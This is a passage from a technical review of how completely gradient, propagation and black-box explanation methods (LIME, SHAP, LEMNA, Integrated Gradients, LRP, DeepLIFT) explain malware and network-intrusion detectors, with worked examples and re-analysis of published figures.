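The printed 66.3% could be correct if the true pass rate for benign apps is the 31% given in the main text and the 24.2% in the table is a mistake. A rate of 31% gives 66.2%, and an unrounded rate of 30.8% would give exactly 66.3%.

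But the numbers fit together better if the 24.2% is right and the team's data contained a smaller share of benign apps than the full dataset. With a benign share of 87%, the formula gives 66.3%. That share also fits the first version of the paper, which reported pass rates of 32.6% and 99.1%, with 58.6% incomplete overall. Those pass rates give 58.8% incomplete with a benign share of 87%, but 64.5% with the full dataset's share.

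The detector's accuracy is further evidence. The team reports a precision of 92.6% (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and a recall of 92.4% (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). On data with 4.3% malware, these figures would give an accuracy of 99.4%. The reported accuracy of 98.0% requires about 13% malware, which again leaves 87% benign. The same calculation gives the correct class shares for VulDeePecker but not for DAMD.

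This remains a guess, because the paper reports using all 129,013 apps. But reduced versions of the dataset exist. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) submitted the apps to a virus-scanning service again, and at least one scanner flagged 12,496 of those labelled benign. Removing them left 42,333 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, a benign share of 88%. Some of the apps counted as benign in these statistics may therefore not be benign.

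The pass rates for each class are safer to quote than the overall figures because they don't depend on the mix of benign and malicious inputs, which can be very different in a research dataset than in actual use.

### What the count can and can't tell us

The study's 66.3% figure for Drebin+ is the share of inputs below a threshold, not the share of explanations that were empty. The team didn't publish how many relevance vectors were zero, constant or missing.

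Some inputs below the threshold probably have usable explanations. In the earlier example of an app with 101 features, only one of which mattered, ten switched labels were usually enough to identify it, but the test requires 25. The team considered 20 sufficient in the first version of the paper. Chance also affects the result. An input whose true opposite-class share is 4% will still pass about 15% of the time, and one with a share of 6% will fail about as often.

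A failed explanation can also contain nonzero values. *Don't Paint It Black* includes a small test of LEMNA on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to explain why a network recognised a 1. Deleting pixels never changed the label, and LEMNA returned what the team calls a random explanation. An analyst could easily have mistaken it for a real one.

The study also gives a single failure count for LIME, LEMNA and SHAP, although the three methods would not fail on exactly the same inputs. The count is based on the sampling used for LIME and LEMNA. It is least reliable for SHAP, which draws more masks and chooses them differently. It also ignores any differences in score among perturbations with the same label. Readers therefore can't use it to tell which of the three methods is the most complete.

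The points so far suggest that the test is too strict, but passing it doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. The clearest example is DAMD, where 55% of inputs pass by the printed figures. In a separate experiment, the team explained the same inputs three times and measured how many of the 50 highest-ranked features recurred from one run to the next. The average overlap was 1.7% for LIME, 4.7% for LEMNA and 14.8% for SHAP. If passing inputs had reproducible explanations, the average would have been at least 55%.

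LEMNA mostly missed the important instructions. Deleting the ones it ranked highest barely affected the network's confidence in its original prediction, while deleting those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest reduced it sharply. So the low overlap doesn't seem to be explained by hundreds of instructions being equally important, which would have made any 50 of them a good choice. LEMNA's failure isn't surprising, because 500 labels are far too few to determine hundreds of thousands of coefficients, however evenly the labels divide between the classes.

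One of the team's examples comes from GoldDream, a malware family that intercepts text messages and phone calls and sends the information to an external server. It does the intercepting in a method called onReceive. The team examined a section of this method, which LEMNA marked as irrelevant while giving substantial relevance to 2,048 other features. LRP highlighted instructions in that section and gave the analyst only 14 features to check. Among malicious apps, 94.8% of DAMD's inputs pass.

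The problem is milder for the smaller detectors. About 86% of the PDF documents passed the test, but on average only 45% of LIME's ten highest-ranked features recurred between runs. The test therefore misses many explanations fitted to noise, and it also fails some inputs that a black-box method could explain. The published data don't show which of these opposite errors is larger.

No one appears to have repeated the count on newer malware detectors, and later work on intrusion detection has used a different test. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) cites two more recent malware collections that would be suitable, BODMAS and EMBER2024. Repeating the count would take little computation, since it requires only 500 model queries per input and doesn't involve running an explanation method. Counting and reporting the empty, constant and missing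 vectors for each method would take more computing time, but it would measure directly what the threshold only approximates.

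## Do gradient and propagation methods always give a meaningful explanation?

White-box methods can nearly always compute a relevance vector, but it may be all zeros, and even a nonzero vector may have little to do with the prediction. Warnecke and colleagues wrote that several of these methods are complete by definition because they calculate relevance directly from the network's weights. They didn't test this, and their count of switched labels doesn't apply to white-box methods, so they based their completeness ratings for Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP only on this argument.

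The definition in Warnecke's thesis links degenerate explanations to ill-posed optimisation problems. These three methods don't solve an optimisation problem, so under that definition, the claim that they always give a meaningful explanation can't be false. But a row of zeros is equally unhelpful to an analyst whether or not a regression produced it. If zeros count as empty whatever their origin, each of the three methods has inputs it can't explain.

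### Gradients

Gradients sets rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is zero wherever the output is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with one input as an example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output depends only on x. This problem is usually called saturation.

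The two-indicator malware detector from earlier shows how saturation affects binary features. It could be a small ReLU network, g(x) = 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), which outputs 1 if an app has both indicators and 0 otherwise. The table compares this network with the earlier smooth score, s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(6 − 4x₁ − 4x₂)). Each pair of numbers gives x₁ and x₂, and Integrated Gradients uses an all-zero baseline.

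| Indicators in the app | Gradients, ReLU version | Integrated Gradients, ReLU version | Gradients, smooth version | Integrated Gradients, smooth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.44 |
| only x₁ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.117, 0 |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

On the ReLU version, both methods return zeros for every benign app, as SHAP did when it explained labels, because the network's single hidden unit is inactive for those apps. A detector like Drebin+ has hundreds of hidden units, and Gradients returns only zeros if every route from the features to the output is inactive or the routes cancel exactly. That should be rare, but under Definition 4, one such app makes the method incomplete for that detector.

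The smooth version shows an advantage of Gradients over deletion methods. For the app with only x₁, Gradients gives the missing indicator the same value as the one that is present. The drawback is that the ten features with the highest values for an app may include some the app doesn't have.

Rounding can also set every entry of the explanation vector to zero. Many detectors end in a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), whose derivative is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, 1 + exp(−17) rounds to exactly 1. At z = 17 the computed sigmoid is therefore 1, and a program that uses this formula gets a derivative of 1 × 0 = 0 instead of about 0.00000004. The chain rule multiplies every feature's gradient by this derivative, so all the gradients become exactly zero. The computed derivative at z = −17 is still nonzero, so if an output of 1 means malicious,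 this failure affects only very confident malware verdicts, whereas black-box methods mostly fail on benign files.

The remedy is to differentiate the score before the sigmoid. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, do the equivalent for image classifiers by leaving out the final softmax, the counterpart of the sigmoid for many classes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, had a related rounding problem when they changed features directly, because the computed output didn't change if the changes to the features were too small.

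### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation at the input by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the baseline x′:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2 − 0, gives a relevance of 1, which is the full change in output.

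Because of the sum property, the values can't all be zero unless the input and the baseline have the same output. SHAP has the same guarantee when it explains scores. This suggests that some of the white-box advantage in the security study comes from using scores instead of labels, rather than from reading the weights.

The guarantee is weakest for benign files. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero. A benign file also has a malware score near zero, so its attributions sum to almost zero. They can still be informative if positive and negative values cancel out, but the sum property doesn't ensure that they are.

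The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) causes a second problem. Any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero relevance, however much the network depends on it. With an all-zero baseline, a permission that an app doesn't request can never receive relevance. An average Drebin+ app lacks more than 99.9% of the possible features, so nearly all of its relevance values are zero regardless of the network. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) derives the same result for SHAP with a single reference input, where replacing a feature with an identical value changes nothing.

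Changing the baseline changes which features get zero attribution. Suppose we explain the app with only x₁ by comparing it with an app that has both indicators. The smooth score falls from 0.88 to 0.12 along the path, and Integrated Gradients assigns the whole −0.76 to x₂. The analyst learns that the app's low score depends on the absence of x₂, but x₁, which the two apps share, now gets zero. Whether a benign verdict should be explained by an absent feature is a separate question. The problem is milder for detectors that turn tokens or instructions into vectors, because an ordinary token's vector is rarely all zeros.

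Integrated Gradients can also return zeros because programs approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Take a detector that flags an app with any one of 100 indicators, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)), and an app that has all 100. The output reaches 1 after the first hundredth of the path and stays there. Warnecke and colleagues used 64 steps on most detectors. If these fall at 1/64, 2/64 and so on, as in the formula of Sundararajan and colleagues, they all land on the flat part and the explanation is empty, although the correct value is 0.01 per indicator. Black-box methods have trouble with redundant indicators too, but here the failure is easy to detect because the values add up to 0 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation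 network.

Long, nearly flat stretches of the path can affect the result even with enough steps. A perfectly flat stretch contributes nothing, but small gradients over most of the path can add up to a noticeable share of the total. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how gradients from the saturated part of the path affect the total, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes computing attributions where the model makes its decision instead.

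### LRP and DeepLIFT

Warnecke and colleagues ran LRP with the epsilon rule. At each step down through the network, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

where aᵢ is the unit's activation, wᵢⱼ its weight on unit j above, zⱼ the total input to unit j, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. They set ε to 0.001. Because aᵢ multiplies everything, a feature with a value of 0 gets a relevance of 0. LRP therefore has the same blind spot as Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, but the user can't move it by picking another baseline.

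In ReLU networks, LRP without ε reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input, as both Sixt and colleagues and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) note. It therefore also suffers from saturation. For the ReLU version of the two-indicator detector, its attributions are all zero on every benign app.

The constant ε also causes a small failure. Suppose a detector's score is z = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.3x₃, and an app has the second and third features, so its score is 0. Without ε, LRP would have to divide 0 by 0 and could not give an explanation. With ε, it returns (0, 0, 0), whereas the gradient times the input is (0, 0.3, −0.3). For a linear score like this one, LRP with ε multiplies each contribution by |z|/(|z| + ε). With ε = 0.001, that makes little difference unless the score is very close to 0, but the detector is least certain about apps with such scores.

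In the one-input example of Sundararajan and colleagues, DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 avoids the flat region by comparing f(2) with f(0), and finds a change of 1. Like Integrated Gradients, it gives zero attribution to features that match the reference. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), which compares explanation methods on security tasks, calls the choice of reference critical for accurate attribution.

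Warnecke and colleagues left DeepLIFT out because it is closely related to Integrated Gradients. The results of Bhusal and colleagues partly support this choice. For a PDF malware detector, the two methods gave the same ten top features in the same order. But on a sequence of ten log events that a second network had flagged as anomalous, DeepLIFT ranked the first event as most relevant, while Integrated Gradients ranked a different one highest. A security expert with over ten years of experience agreed with Integrated Gradients and said that the first event shouldn't have ranked highly.

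DeepLIFT values also depend on how someone has built the network. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that have the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with an all-zero reference, DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Both sum to the output, 1. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks because it depends only on the function, not its layout. A developer who rewrites a detector without changing any of its verdicts could therefore get different explanations from DeepLIFT or LRP.

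### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks. It multiplies the activations of each filter in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that filter, adds up the results at each position, and applies a ReLU:

map(p) = ReLU(w₁A₁(p) + … + w_KA_K(p))

where A_k(p) is the activation of filter k at position p and w_k is that filter's average gradient. The last step keeps only positions that count in favour of the class. If no position does, the whole map is blank.

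A malware detector could easily be in this situation. Suppose all its filters detect suspicious instruction patterns, so each one lowers the benign score when it responds, and the network classifies an app as benign because the filters respond only weakly. Every w_k for the benign class is then negative, and the ReLU sets the entire map to zero. Leaving out the ReLU would restore the negative values. Warnecke and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM because it doesn't support recurrent networks, although it could run on a convolutional detector like DAMD.

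### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A vector can also be full of values and carry almost no information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in image classifiers in two ways. First, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, either working back from the output layer or changing one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce very different maps in both tests.

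Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of Gradients that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random. In the first of the two equivalent networks above, the output falls as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1, but guided backpropagation gives x₂ a relevance of zero for every input because it discards negative values.

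Integrated Gradients was harder to classify. With random weights, its map of a test image still showed the shape of the bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value remained similar. When Adebayo and colleagues included the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. They attribute the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input, and found it especially prominent in sparse images with a background of zeros.

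Malware feature vectors are far sparser than photographs. With an all-zero baseline, the explanations of a trained Drebin+ network and a random one would agree on the features that the app lacks, which make up more than 99.9% of the total. An analyst who reads only the highest values would see features that the app has, and might find them plausible for either network. To be informative on such data, a randomisation test should compare only the attributions of features that are present, including their signs.

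*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results of the weight test depend on the data. It repeated the test on purpose-built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. It still accepts that a method should depend on the model, so it weakens the verdict on guided backpropagation more than the case for testing. Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomised the layers of its image classifier one after another and took the low similarity between the maps as evidence that they reflect the model.

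Sixt and colleagues found a mathematical reason why some propagation methods fail. Several of them use the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance down only through positive contributions. Each layer then acts as a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which maps every vector onto the same direction.

Suppose a network has two units per layer, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts entirely in the first output unit arrives five layers down as (0.50016, 0.49984). If it starts in the second, it arrives as (0.49984, 0.50016), so the explanations for the two classes are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" could hardly be told apart in VGG-16, a deep image classifier. For a malware detector, the same features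 would then seem to explain both a benign and a malicious verdict.

The paper's abstract lists LRP among the failing methods, but only some LRP rules fail. The rule without ε is equivalent to the gradient times the input and doesn't converge to one direction, so the result doesn't undermine the LRP scores that Warnecke and colleagues obtained with a very small ε. DeepLIFT also passed, because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, it failed. They concede that convergence to one direction may be desirable for PatternNet, which is designed to recover the signal in the data. That defence is fair if the aim is to describe the input, but not if an analyst wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

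### An impossibility theorem

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to methods with the sum property, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the two with the best guarantees against empty explanations. The methods must also be linear in the sense that if a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

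A user might use the relevance vector to guess whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Any way of guessing has one guaranteed probability of being correct for models whose output rises and another for models whose output falls. For a coin toss, each probability is ½, so they add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the vector can give a sum above 1, provided that the class of models is rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions.

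The sum property can force a feature to have the same relevance in two models that respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose each model has one feature, x. The first is f(x) = x, and the second rises as 3x up to x = ½ and then falls as 2 − x. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, the relevance at x = 1 must be 1 in both. Yet raising x slightly above 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. A relevance of zero can also mislead, because a model's output can rise and fall between the baseline and the input, return to its baseline value, and still react strongly to small changes near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

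The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, explained 20 test examples, and checked the conclusions by changing the features directly. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The choice of baseline mattered, and the researchers saw no way to know the right one in advance without strong additional knowledge.

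However, the theorem doesn't directly apply to Drebin+ or Mimicus+, because it assumes features with a continuous range of values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features only if these take more than a few values. A binary feature, such as a permission, can't increase slightly. The same limitation applies to their positive result that Gradients reliably detects whether the output reacts to sufficiently small changes. For example, if the model is f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, removing a binary feature changes the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient is 0 with or without the feature.

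Detectors with binary features have a related problem that the theorem doesn't cover. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ agree on every possible app, yet for an app with both features, Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) for the first and (⅔, ⅓) for the second. The integration path passes through fractional values for permissions, so the explanation depends on how the network behaves on inputs that no app can produce.

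Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. In one of their examples, finding out whether a model reacts to any of ten continuous features takes about 20,000 queries. With binary features, one query per feature shows what deleting that feature alone would do, so an average Drebin+ app needs about 48 queries. Like QII, deleting features one at a time misses redundant indicators.

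Later theoretical work has added further limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, and proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the prediction to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Completeness here is a property of the ranking and is unrelated to Definition 4. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which roughly means that equally good models can differ on which of two features matters more. The two separate counts of JavaScript elements in Mimicus+ are an obvious candidate for such a pair. A computer has checked the proof, but this confirms only that the conclusion follows from the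 assumptions. The result also concerns explanations across models, and doesn't rule out explaining the particular network in use.

### What "complete by definition" secures

The claim holds in a narrower sense. Given access to the weights, a developer can compute a vector of numbers for practically any input, and Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP return the same vector each time. This rules out most missing explanations and noise from random sampling, but the numbers can still be zero or uninformative.

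In the results of Warnecke and colleagues, whether a method is marked as complete predicts little about its accuracy. They removed the top-ranked features step by step and measured how much of the network's confidence in its original prediction remained, so lower scores are better. Averaged over the four detectors, LIME scored 0.582 and Gradients 0.600, although LIME is marked as incomplete and Gradients as complete. On VulDeePecker, LIME scored 0.571 and Gradients 0.856. Integrated Gradients and LRP had the best averages, at 0.431 and 0.454.

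A vector with many zeros is not necessarily a bad explanation either. On DAMD, Integrated Gradients marked almost all of an app's instructions as irrelevant, yet it had the best accuracy score of the six methods, at 0.499 (lower is better). Gradients scored 0.858 on the same apps.

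## What happens when completeness is measured in other ways?

Later studies of network intrusion detectors used "completeness" to mean other things. Wei and colleagues asked whether the latest piece of traffic contains enough information to explain an alarm. Osvaldo Arreche, Mustafa Abdallah and others altered the features that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the detector's classification changed. White-box methods scored from 0% to 100% on this test, and the scores depend heavily on the detector and the test's settings as well as on the explanations.

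### How xNIDS explains past traffic

Many intrusion detectors judge the current input together with the k inputs before it:

yₜ = f(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₖ)

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA normally perturb only the latest packet, xₜ. That may be enough to explain a flood of near-identical packets. But an attacker scanning a network for weaknesses tries several protocols in turn, and the latest packet uses only one of them, so an explanation of that packet can't show that the other protocols mattered.

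xNIDS, the system built by Wei and colleagues, perturbs earlier inputs too:

1. It finds out how far back to look by running the detector on only the last l inputs. If the output differs from the original by 0.01 or more, it doubles l, and otherwise it halves l to see whether fewer would do. It stops after ten updates at most. Ten doublings from a single input reach 1,024, the longest history in the experiments.
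2. It discards earlier inputs that don't matter. It removes those from one host at a time, then those of one protocol at a time, and checks that the output stays close to the original.
3. It perturbs the remaining inputs, favouring recent ones. Input i is chosen with probability D(i)/ΣD(j), where D is a weight that falls with age. Three earlier inputs with weights of 3, 2 and 1 would have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.
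4. It fits a linear regression to the detector's outputs, with related features in groups.

The groups are there because the fields of a packet depend on each other. A TCP port number means something only if the packet uses TCP, and a packet that uses TCP doesn't use UDP. The regression minimises

(1/2n) Σ(y − g)² + (1 − α)λ Σ √p_q ‖β_q‖ + αλ Σ|βᵢ|

where n is the number of perturbations, g is the regression's prediction, and β_q holds the p_q coefficients of group q. The first penalty removes whole groups and the second removes single features. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.05, so most of the penalty falls on groups, and λ to 0.2.

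Like LIME's lasso penalty, a penalty of this size could by itself produce empty explanations. For the flagged app with two indicators, each indicator's covariance with the label is 0.125. That is below 0.2, so with one feature per group the explanation would be all zeros. Standardising the features would prevent this by doubling the covariances to 0.25. Wei and colleagues tuned λ on their own detectors, where it evidently worked, but anyone who uses the same value on data with a different scale should check for all-zero explanations.

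### What Wei and colleagues counted

They tested xNIDS on four detectors. Kitsune is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal traffic and raises an alarm when it reproduces an input badly. ODDS is a recurrent network that looks for bots in sequences of 30 web requests. RNN-IDS (recurrent) and AE-IDS (an autoencoder) both use NSL-KDD, an older benchmark of connection records.

They took the definition of completeness and the 5% threshold from Warnecke and colleagues. Setting benign features to zero rarely changes the label, so they replaced some benign values with values from malicious samples. They report that this easily satisfies the threshold but don't say how many inputs passed.

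The accuracy experiment in the same paper illustrates the difference. The team altered the top-ranked features of benign samples in both ways and measured how often the detector classified the result as an anomaly. The last column of the table comes from a separate count of attack samples.

| Detector | Anomalous after setting features to zero | Anomalous after swapping in malicious values | Attack samples with enough information in the current input |
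|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 8.4% | 23.9% | 73.9% |
| ODDS | 2.8% | 21.8% | 63.8% |
| RNN-IDS | 7.1% | 27.9% | 69.6% |
| AE-IDS | 5.9% | 28.1% | 69.6% |

Swapping raises the rate by a factor of 2.8 for Kitsune and 3.9 for RNN-IDS, so the claim by Wei and colleagues that it raises the rate at least fourfold on all datasets is true only of the average. The rates are also averages over samples, so they don't show how many individual inputs would reach 5%. For example, a rate of 24% could mean that about a quarter of the samples switch every time and the rest never do.

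Swapping also makes the threshold much easier to meet. Replacing every feature of a benign input with the values from an attack the detector flags reproduces that attack, so the detector will flag the result. The opposite-class share then depends largely on how many features the experimenter chooses to swap. The explanation also changes meaning, because it now describes how the benign input differs from a particular attack. For benign traffic, that may be more useful to know than the effect of zeros, but the resulting pass rate isn't comparable with the 24.2% for benign Drebin+ apps.

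The last column, the paper's main completeness result, gives the percentage of attack samples whose current input contains enough information for a non-degenerate explanation. Wei and colleagues conclude that at least 26% of attacks need history to be explained, and that methods that ignore history are likely to fail on them. For ODDS, the figure is 36%.

They don't state how they decided whether a sample had enough information. RNN-IDS and AE-IDS have the same figure, 69.6%, although they are different networks, which suggests that the count reflects the dataset more than the detectors. Kitsune's figure may be higher because its 115 features are statistics over five time windows, so its current input already summarises recent traffic.

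The xNIDS paper also gives no completeness percentage for xNIDS or the five methods it was compared with (LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Integrated Gradients and LRP). It only grades them as strong, medium or weak, and puts xNIDS above all five. Integrated Gradients and LRP were complete in the ranking of Warnecke and colleagues, but not here, because the requirement has changed. A method can return a full relevance vector for every packet and still leave out the packets that caused the alarm.

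The stability results are better evidence that the competing black-box methods performed poorly. The average share of top features that recurred between runs was 42–64% for LIME, 47–56% for SHAP and 36–52% for LEMNA, depending on the detector, compared with 81–91% for xNIDS. So even when the black-box methods returned values, many of their top features probably ranked there by chance.

### The class-change test

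In *E-XAI*, Arreche, Guntur and Roberts (2024) adapted the six criteria of Warnecke and colleagues to network intrusion detection. They applied the criteria to SHAP and LIME, using seven kinds of model and three datasets, and concluded that both methods still needed improvement before being used in production. Arreche and Abdallah then ran a reduced form of the completeness experiment on DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*.

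The datasets are the same in both studies. RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 contains real traffic, with 29 features and three classes. CICIDS-2017 has 78 features and seven classes, and NSL-KDD has 41 features and five classes. For the white-box study, Arreche and Abdallah trained deep neural networks to name the class and took 100 samples from each one. The test goes as follows:

1. Explain the sample and rank its features.
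2. Set the top feature to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and ask the network for a class each time.
3. If the class changes, stop and count the explanation as valid.
4. If it doesn't, set the feature to |original value − 1|, leave it there, and repeat the process with the next feature.
5. If the class still hasn't changed after the last permitted feature, count the explanation as invalid.

Any change of class counts, including a change from one attack to another. E-XAI allowed five features, and the white-box study allowed two. These are the percentages of valid explanations in the white-box study:

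| Dataset | Class | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | Normal | 0% | 90% | 96% |
| | Denial of service | 24% | 84% | 99% |
| | Port scan | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| CICIDS-2017 | Normal | 87% | 40% | 81% |
| | Denial of service | 43% | 83% | 97% |
| | Port scan | 98% | 31% | 0% |
| | Bot | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| | Brute force | 100% | 31% | 81% |
| | Infiltration | 98% | 3% | 0% |
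| | Web attack | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| NSL-KDD | Normal | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| | Denial of service | 3% | 3% | 22% |
| | Probe | 12% | 16% | 24% |
| | User to root | 13% | 46% | 20% |
| | Remote to local | 30% | 34% | 33% |

(In the last two classes, an attacker gains administrator rights on a machine or gains access from outside.)

No method is reliably good. LRP scores 100% on port scans in one dataset and 0% in another, and DeepLIFT does almost exactly the reverse. With 100 samples per class, a small difference such as 33% versus 34% isn't meaningful, but the gap between 100% and 0% is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

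Unlike in the malware study, benign traffic also generally does no worse than attacks. An important difference is that Warnecke and colleagues could only delete features, while the class-change test can also increase their values and so add signs of an attack to normal traffic.

Arreche and Abdallah describe the comparison with SHAP and LIME in words. On NSL-KDD, SHAP was best or joint best in every class, so it must have scored at least 46% on user-to-root attacks and at least 21% on normal traffic. On CICIDS-2017, SHAP equalled or beat all three white-box methods on normal, brute-force and bot traffic, so it must have reached 100% on brute force. LIME did worst overall on both datasets. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, they describe Integrated Gradients and LRP as slightly worse than SHAP and LIME on denial-of-service attacks and port scans but clearly better on normal traffic. This must be a mistake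 for LRP on port scans, where it scored 100% and so could not have been worse than SHAP or LIME.

### Does the two-feature limit explain the low scores?

Arreche and Abdallah still regard white-box methods as complete. They attribute the low scores to altering only two features, which they say was necessary because of memory limits, and they repeat Warnecke and colleagues' argument that methods with access to the weights are inherently complete.

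The test stops as soon as the class changes, so allowing more features can raise a score but never lower it. On NSL-KDD, SHAP was allowed five features and the white-box methods two, so SHAP's lead there may come entirely from the extra three. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SHAP explains these networks better.

But the limit can't explain the differences among the white-box methods, which all had two attempts. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, LRP found one or two features that changed the class for every port scan it explained. So unless LRP and DeepLIFT explained different samples or different versions of the network, two features were enough and DeepLIFT never ranked a suitable pair at the top. The networks may have differed because iNNvestigate, the software used for Integrated Gradients and LRP, doesn't accept networks that end in a softmax. Removing the softmax from a trained network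 wouldn't change which class has the highest score, but training a separate network without it could.

Memory is a weak reason for the limit. The software ran out of memory when the researchers called Integrated Gradients and LRP repeatedly, and their procedure for single samples does compute a new explanation after every small change. But calculating the score requires only one ranking of the original sample's features and up to 11 predictions per feature, or 55 for five features. The 15 classes contain 1,500 samples in total, and in the study's timing experiment, both methods explained 10,000 samples in under ten seconds. DeepLIFT had no memory problem, so the researchers could have used five features for it.

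Their theoretical argument makes white-box completeness impossible to test. They write that if a white-box explanation is wrong, the fault probably lies with the model, because the method reads the model directly. But if LRP and DeepLIFT explained the same network, its faults can't account for a result of 0% for one method and 100% for the other.

The researchers' rule is also strict: a single invalid explanation disqualifies a method. Only three of the 45 scores in the table are 100%, so by this rule no method is complete on any of the datasets. The researchers nevertheless call white-box methods superior on completeness overall in their summary, although in the accompanying table each side leads on one dataset and they share the third.

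The class-change test checks whether one or two highly ranked features can change the verdict, which is closer to a test of accuracy. Its scores therefore don't refute the narrower claim that white-box methods return a vector for practically every input.

### Correct explanations that fail

A correct explanation can fail the test if the evidence is spread over many features. Suppose a detector scores each connection by averaging ten features between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm at 0.6 or above. A connection with all ten features at 1 scores 1.0. With an all-zero baseline, the correct relevance is 0.1 for each feature, which is what both Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values give.

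The test sets one feature to 0, which lowers the score to 0.9, and then a second, which lowers it to 0.8. That score is still an alarm, so the explanation counts as invalid. With five attempts, the score would reach 0.5 and the same explanation would count as valid. No ranking of the ten features could have passed with two attempts, so the failure gives no information about the method.

A connection with only six of the features at 1 scores exactly 0.6, so setting any one of the six to 0 ends the alarm. An explanation that gives all the relevance to one of them and none to the other five passes the test immediately, even though all six contributed equally. The test is therefore easiest to pass near the boundary between two classes and on detectors that rely on very few features, which are also the easiest for an attacker to evade.

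In real traffic data, evidence is likely to be spread across several features. CICIDS-2017 includes both the standard deviation of packet length and its square, the variance, along with several closely related measures of average packet size. If a network uses all of them, altering two leaves the others in place. Altering the variance without the standard deviation also creates traffic that cannot exist. When Arreche and Abdallah removed LRP's top features from this dataset and retrained the network, its accuracy stayed the same or rose. They suggest that all the features contribute almost equally or that relationships among them keep accuracy up. Either would make a two-feature test hard to pass.

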